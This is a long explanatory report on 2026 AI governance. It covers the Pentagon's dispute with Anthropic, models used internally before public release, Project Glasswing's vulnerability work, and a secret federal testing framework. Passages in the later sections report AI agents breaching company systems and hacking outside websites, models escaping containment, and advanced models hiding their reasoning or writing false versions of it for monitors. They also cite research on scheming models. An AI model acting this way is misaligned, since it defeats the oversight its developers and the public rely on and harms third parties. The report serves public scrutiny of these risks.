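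The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war on Iran began the following day, while Hegseth's department was still using Claude under the phase-out.

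Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. The next day Michael, who had just written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei a new draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here." The department and Anthropic did not reach a deal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. It had accepted a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater".

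### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9. Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on March 26, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused to do the same on April 8. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's reasoning, which weighed one company's financial losses against judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime. The final rulings also differed.

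| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law that grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on the department's computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
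| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas explained that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. He read the law as not requiring a bad motive. Judge Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

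The judges also drew different conclusions from Anthropic's lack of access to a model once it is in use. Michael's memo had warned of back doors, but the government retreated from that claim in San Francisco and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Katsas replied that the department will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. At the hearing in May he worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He has a point, because tests before use may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, but that is a reason for caution about every company's models.

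On free speech, the two courts interpreted the same events in opposite ways. Law professor Eugene Volokh's Reason article *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who noted that the department had tolerated Anthropic's public campaigning for years and acted only when the company refused the contract term. Judge Lin noted that the department had tolerated the restrictions for two years and acted only after the quarrel became public. Amodei made his refusal and his public criticism in the same statement, so the timing doesn't show which one prompted the department to act. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier was about the contract, which supports Katsas. But Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk, which is direct evidence for Lin's view.

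Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive, subversive acts, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the legal commentator Frazier makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

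On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, and the exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now. On that date Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

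### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to remember which orders each program might not carry out. Michael also said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions if the department phoned for permission, which would work poorly during an attack. Amodei agreed that the department, not a company, makes military decisions.

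Anthropic argues that a seller may decline a sale, especially when it knows how its product fails. It offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had plenty of suppliers to choose from. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, keeping the two limits would have had little effect on its plans, though a general might still object to a company's lawyers deciding what counts as "autonomous".

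The government has the better case on who should run a war, though Anthropic argues more convincingly that a company shouldn't be punished for refusing. As Judge Lin pointed out, the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else without telling every defense contractor to shun the company. This is possible only while there are other suppliers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a government will be less willing to accept a company's veto once a model becomes indispensable, and that such disputes make nationalization more plausible.

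"All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The department's lawyers decide first what is lawful, and if the operation is secret, few outsiders can challenge their decision. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it. The argument from democracy would be much stronger if Congress set the limits itself and could check that the department followed them.

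Employees had less influence in 2026 than they had at Google in 2018. People at Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, and added, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a CNBC transcript that Techdirt quotes.

### The five questions

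| Question | Drone video, 2017–2018 | Claude in military use, 2024–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knew first, and for how long? | Companies and universities had the method first and published it. Google's part stayed out of the press for about six months. | Anthropic knew the model first, and the public could use the commercial version. Only the military and some contractors knew what the military did with it. |
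| Who was told, and by what duty? | Maven's team had to report to the deputy secretary. Google's employees found out informally. | The department had to notify congressional committees about the risk designation. It had no duty to tell Anthropic how it used Claude. |
| Who could intervene? | The department and Congress could stop the program. Google's employees could only make it change supplier. | The department could stop using Claude, and courts could review the ban. Anthropic could withhold new models but could not switch off old ones. |
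| What could outsiders verify? | They could read the founding memo and test similar software, but not check Maven's accuracy in combat. | They could test the commercial Claude and read the court records, but not the records of the Minab strike. |
| How did it become public? | The Pentagon announced Maven, and the press revealed Google's part. | Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership. Later details came from press reports, public statements and lawsuits. |

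## AI models that companies use before the public sees them

A developer's own staff usually have a frontier model for a while before any customer gets it. That includes the Pentagon, which received Claude as a finished model when anyone could buy the commercial version. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini were all used inside their companies for months before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). During those months, outsiders know only what the company tells them or what somebody leaks.

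### From training to general release

| Stage | What happens | Who can use the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Computers adjust the model's internal numbers on huge amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions | The team that builds it |
| Internal testing | Staff measure what it can do and look for dangerous behavior | Staff, and any outside or government testers the company invites |
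| Internal deployment | Employees use it for their own work, such as writing code | Employees |
| Limited release | Selected organizations use it under a contract | Those organizations |
| General release | The company sells it openly | Almost anyone, usually with safeguards that block some requests |

These stages overlap. Employees may use an early version while training continues, and a company may make a version with no safeguards to use in its own tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. A company can use a model for a great deal of work at this stage and may never release it.

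### The olympiad model of 2025

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. That was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the proofs but did not release the model. GPT-5, released in early August, was a different model, and at the end of that month AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI would not release the gold-medal model for months.

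The lead time was only a few days, because the students had taken the exam earlier the same week. But the public knew about the capability long before anyone outside the company could use it. A mathematician who read OpenAI's announcement could check the five proofs but couldn't give the model a problem of her own, whereas anyone who read the academic papers on public-key cryptography in the 1970s could try the method.

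Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI. OpenAI's model was months ahead of those the public could use, but barely ahead of its closest rival's.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes in more detail how another model, Claude Mythos Preview, came into use inside the company. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage company systems. Employees began using it on February 24, 2026. The review did not catch everything, since Anthropic also reports finding problems in its safety processes after internal use had begun.

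The public learned of the model in March, when a security lapse in Anthropic's website software exposed a draft blog post about it, according to Futurism's *The Mythos of Amodei*. The company then confirmed that the model existed. On April 7, six weeks after employees had started using the model, Anthropic formally announced it and said it would not release it to the general public.

The reason was the model's skill at breaking into software. It could find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's own developers don't know about, and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples that developers have since fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million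 times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so other companies could expect the same abilities as their models improved.

According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's written safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company made that decision separately and could have decided otherwise.

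### Who got access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered the model to selected organizations for defensive security work, in a program called Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed organizations also got access because they build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. When the public heard about the program, some partners had been using the model for several weeks, and Anthropic had been discussing it with US officials.

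The first group included few organizations from power, water, healthcare or communications, and European institutions were largely missing. Payment Expert (2026) reported that no bank based in Europe appeared to have access. The Decoder, citing Politico, reported that most European cyber agencies had had little contact with Anthropic, while Britain was already running its own tests.

European officials objected that they could not judge a danger to their banks and networks without seeing the model. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP also quoted European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who warned that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission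 access to a new model of its own. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports Regnier had also argued that Anthropic, by signing the EU's code of practice, had accepted a duty to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

The White House also held up access, blocking Anthropic's proposal to add about 70 organizations for several weeks, according to The Next Web. By then, euro-area finance ministers were discussing what to do about their lack of access. In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access. A few days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing.

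On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company looked for organizations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, all friendly to the United States and seven of them in the EU. According to Dastin (2026), Anthropic again declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not check how it had applied its criteria.

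### How many flaws were fixed

A flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws that all its Claude models, not only Mythos Preview, have found since November 2025 in open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

| Step, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
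| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so the reported flaws in the table are not just a subset of the checked ones. Nobody had yet had time to report many of the confirmed flaws.

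*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, gave a harsher verdict. It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and just 15 new fixes since September, while the models had added nearly 12,000 findings. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is unfair because most of those findings are guesses that no person has checked, but Anthropic's own total of 629 fixes is still small.

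Neither count includes flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch never appear in the ledger. Anthropic said in June that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some sign of the repairs is visible from outside the program. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The total number of fixes is probably much higher than 629, but nobody outside the program can calculate it.

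Anthropic did make individual findings checkable. When it records a flaw, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the description, and releases the description later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash. This is a milder form of the problem with GCHQ's papers on public-key cryptography.

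### Should a company hold a model back?

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have started searching the same software for flaws on the same day. Attackers would have had the easier job, because they need only one usable flaw, while maintainers have to repair them all. AI Frontiers proposed in 2025 that companies treat the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the new model first.

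The delay was only ever going to give defenders a short time to prepare. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have one within 6 to 12 months, and some of them might release it without safeguards. If that forecast is right, the delay helped only if defenders used it. The open-source figures suggest that finding flaws faster did little good where too few people were available to fix them.

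The strongest objection, made in UN Today, is that a private company decided who got access with no government mandate, international oversight or national accountability. The protection did spread beyond the partners, since every organization that runs Linux benefits when a partner fixes it. But a hospital or a bank in Frankfurt also runs software of its own, and nobody was checking that. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need such tools, at a time when about 200 had them. Some partners also had a commercial interest, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft were selling access to the model through their cloud services.

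Delaying the public release seems easier to defend than the way companies were selected for early access. Some companies had to get access first, and those whose software runs on billions of machines were a sensible choice. But an outside body could have reviewed the list, heard appeals from those left off it and checked for conflicts of interest. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organization might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work.

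The delay before public release has become a lasting division between users. In June Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. In September OpenAI planned a similar split for its Astra model, with the strongest hacking abilities limited to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access. An application process is fairer than invitations, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

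### The risks of internal use

A company can keep using a model internally while withholding it from the public. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued in April 2025 that this internal deployment creates its own dangers. The model employees use may have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than any customer would get. Its most valuable use is AI research, because skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. If the model speeds up that research, the company builds a better model sooner, and the better model speeds up the research further.

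A company that uses its best model internally has a reason to stop selling it, since customers include competitors who could use it for their own research. The gap between the best model and the best public model could then widen without outsiders noticing, because they judge progress largely by what companies release.

When AI progress speeds up, the gap between internal and public models grows even if the release delay stays the same. Suppose models improve by 12 points a year on some scale, and the public gets each one three months after the company starts using it. The best public model is then 3 points behind the best internal one. If using AI in research doubles the rate of improvement, the same delay produces a 6-point gap.

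Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. A model might be "scheming", meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the company might unknowingly use it to build its successors. Or the models might do exactly as they are told, and a company could gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic government before any official realized it. They recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, restrict who may use a model and for what, set up an internal oversight board, and give government agencies information about unreleased models. In early 2025, they found no public evidence showing whether companies handled internal models carefully. Some laws now cover these models.

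Later evidence supports some parts of the argument better than others. It clearly shows that internal models can do harm. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached the company's own systems during testing and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* on his blog, thezvi.

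The evidence on automated research is more mixed. Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic says this has made its research significantly faster but doubts that the speed has doubled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low. After seeing some unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim. This criticism of the argument doesn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic reported that by September, METR's tests of a newer model were consistent with the company's view that research was speeding up in line with existing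 trends.

There is less evidence that companies are withholding models to keep them from competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both need revenue, and Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model to the public less than four months after its staff started using the first one.

Members of Congress cannot easily get figures on such incidents. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside the container it was supposed to stay in. Casar (2026) complained in a letter of September 2 that the company had not answered.

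### How large is the gap?

The most detailed figures concern a model Anthropic calls Model 2. The company disclosed it in a risk report on August 14, 2026, and said that staff were using it "heavily" for coding and other work. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions the company routinely trains (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

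The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's in-house index of general ability, it led by 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic did not give it skills that only customers need. This is a guess, but it fits a model meant for internal work. Both results come from Anthropic, and a trust with a role in the company's governance could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not. The report was a month out of date when it appeared, and Anthropic acknowledged in it that its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in the strongest models.

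By November the gap appeared to be much larger. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

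An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a point on which the company agrees with Stix and colleagues. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. If the companies do keep their best models to themselves, they may do so for safety rather than for the competitive reasons the 2025 paper expected, but outsiders still couldn't see the models.

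The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But their claim about capability has independent support. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that produced it. These results are good evidence that the internal models are exceptional at mathematics, but weaker evidence about how far ahead they are in other fields or how dangerous they are.

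Outsiders therefore know that a gap exists, and they can date it in a few cases. They have one company's own measurements for one model last summer. It is reasonable to infer from employees' accounts and some remarkable proofs that the gap has widened since then, but nobody has published a series of measurements that would show it. Even less is public about unreleased models at other developers.

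### The five questions

| Question | Olympiad model, 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview | Stronger internal models, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who knew first, and for how long? | OpenAI, for a few days. The public waited months to use anything similar. | Anthropic's staff, for about a month before the leak and six weeks before the announcement | The companies' staff. For most of these models, the dates are not public. |
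| Who was told, and by what duty? | OpenAI told everyone, by choice. | Anthropic chose to tell partners and US officials early. | Readers of risk reports learn some facts. Newer laws require certain disclosures. |
| Who could intervene? | OpenAI | Anthropic decided on release, and the White House delayed wider access. | Mainly the companies' executives. Employees can object or resign. |
| What could outsiders verify? | The proofs, but not how the model produced them | Published flaws and patches, but not the choice of partners or most of their fixes | Mathematical proofs, but not the models' other abilities or how often they escape control |
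| How did it become public? | OpenAI announced it. | A security lapse exposed it, and Anthropic then announced it. | Through company reports, published results and employees who spoke to the press |

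## Executive Order 14409: the US government asks to see new models first

The US government can see some of the models that companies keep from the public, because the companies have agreed to show them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests these models. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The center later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, bringing the total to five companies.

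By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can also measure capabilities that the safeguards would block. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. The companies decide what to do about the results, which NIST hopes will lead to "voluntary product improvements".

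Access to Claude Mythos Preview was uneven even within the government. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in late April that the NSA and CAISI had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, did not. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported in May, citing unnamed people familiar with White House plans, that under a coming executive order developers would voluntarily share models before release and the NSA might run classified tests on them.

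### What the order of June 2 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a process with four main steps.

| Step | Who decides | What stays secret or undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure how well a model can hack | The three agencies design the tests | The tests are classified |
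| Designate it a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
| Give the government early access | The developer | The terms, which a separate framework would set |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government together | Who qualifies |

In the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supporters said the arrangement would make officials more aware of security risks by giving them an "early look" at certain powerful models.

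The tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, or that hid its reasoning from its developer, would not qualify unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The Commerce Department, through NIST, advises on the design of the tests, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about a designation. Less than a month earlier, NIST had called CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing.

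Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners". This period may end well before the public gets the model, and the order does not stop the company's own staff from using it in the meantime. A draft in May reportedly allowed 90 days. That would have given testers much more time, but companies were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so a competitor could have had something better by the end of a full 90-day review.

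The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, all of which the order left to the framework. Companies need most of these rules because a spy or a disloyal official could copy the model. The rules on use also matter to everyone else, since they would determine whether the NSA may run a company's model in its own operations or only test it.

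The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) highlights this provision. Project Glasswing had mostly left out such organizations at first.

### "Voluntary", and the ninety-minute order

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing system, but this is weaker than the explicit prohibition that Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes. Section 5 leaves every agency the powers it already has under other laws.

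Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau used such a power when it sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within ninety minutes, access to both models was suspended worldwide. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the secret rules, nobody had used this export authority to control access to an AI model before. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. Some organizations that agencies had designated as trusted partners got Mythos 5 back first, and the bureau lifted all the controls on June 30.

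Other developers then worked closely with the government before releasing their models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that OpenAI did so before launching GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave officials a cybersecurity model before its release that month. The nonprofit Protect Democracy alleges, though only "on information and belief", that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. These companies may have cooperated willingly, and Anthropic and OpenAI had been sharing models with CAISI since 2024. But after June 12, any developer thinking of declining had to consider that the government could take a product off the market in an afternoon.

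### How much the government would see in 30 days

Suppose a company's staff use a model for 120 days before anyone outside gets it, and the company gives the government access for the last 30 of those days, the maximum under the order. Officials then have access for 25% of the period of internal use. The 90 days in the May draft would have raised that share to 75%. The order sets no minimum, so a company could grant only ten days, or about 8%.

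The share changes if trusted partners get the model before the public does. If partners receive it on day 91 and the public on day 121, the government's window covers days 61 to 90. Officials would have the model for half of the 120 days if they kept their access after the partners joined, but the order doesn't guarantee continued access.

Some models spend much less time inside the company. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and some partners got access partway through, so a 30-day window would probably have covered the whole time that only staff had access. Anthropic's Model 2 had no planned release, so there was no date to count back from, and the government could get no time with it. Developers may ask officials to assess a model still under development, and a CAISI agreement might also cover such a model, but the order doesn't require either.

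The window is better suited to the dangers of release than to those of internal use. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reported in August, citing people familiar with the discussions, that officials had encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. This timing is sensible because a test of an early version may reveal little about the finished product. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing in July, and a reviewer who first sees a model just before release would miss an incident like that.

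### A finished framework that few people can read

The agencies had until August 1 to write the framework. On August 3, an unnamed White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

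The next day White House staff presented the framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to three unnamed people cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Uninvited companies didn't know what was in it, and neither did American allies who might have wanted access to the models. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, as Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September, so they were largely relying on memory. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

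Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people at these meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The definition they described sounds broader than the order's cyber tests. During the 30 days, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The framework would also limit employees' access, though it's unclear from the accounts whether this means government or company employees. If it means company employees, the review would interrupt internal use as well as delay release.

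The framework excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An early look would be most useful for these releases, because a company can withdraw a closed model after a problem emerges, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The exclusion may have mattered little so far, because the most capable models are closed and the Chinese companies that make many of the best open ones were unlikely to volunteer for tests by the NSA.

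According to the same September report, the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents in which an unreleased model causes real-world harm. Congress had not passed a law on such reporting either.

### What lawmakers said, and what a lawsuit revealed

CAISI's existing testing also became more secretive. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked that CAISI keep working alongside it and keep publishing where possible. He pointed to CAISI's public evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through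 which the center had warned American businesses about security flaws. In August, other lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI, Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with some exceptions. It sued on September 1. It said it wanted only the rules of the process and the names of the participants, not the classified tests. It argued that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify.

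On October 30 the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But it had to list what it was withholding, and the list is the best official evidence about the program so far. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it:

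- A seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the framework.
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government cited national security as one ground for withholding the framework. That exemption applies only to classified information, but in August the official quoted by Axios had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or classified parts of it from the start. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the national security claim.

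The messages show that the government was clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to it, which suggests that companies propose their own customers and officials approve them. That would favor organizations that already buy from a frontier developer over, for example, a volunteer who maintains a free program used by millions.

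### Reports of rejected models

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on December 6, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. His article is mainly about weaknesses in encryption and a government request to pause research on them.

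VandeHei doesn't give a source for this claim, even an anonymous one, or name the models. Some of it may refer to events already public, since the government did pull back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A rejection would be new, because it would mean that officials told a company not to release a model, and the company complied, under an order that gives them no power to block a release. Officials might have persuaded the company, or it might have feared another export directive. Without knowing which, outsiders can't tell whether the government was giving advice or exercising a veto.

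### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence", named the group the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, the members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the head of the government's personnel office, Scott Kupor. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is also a member. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The week before, Trump had announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which their companies would in effect police themselves.

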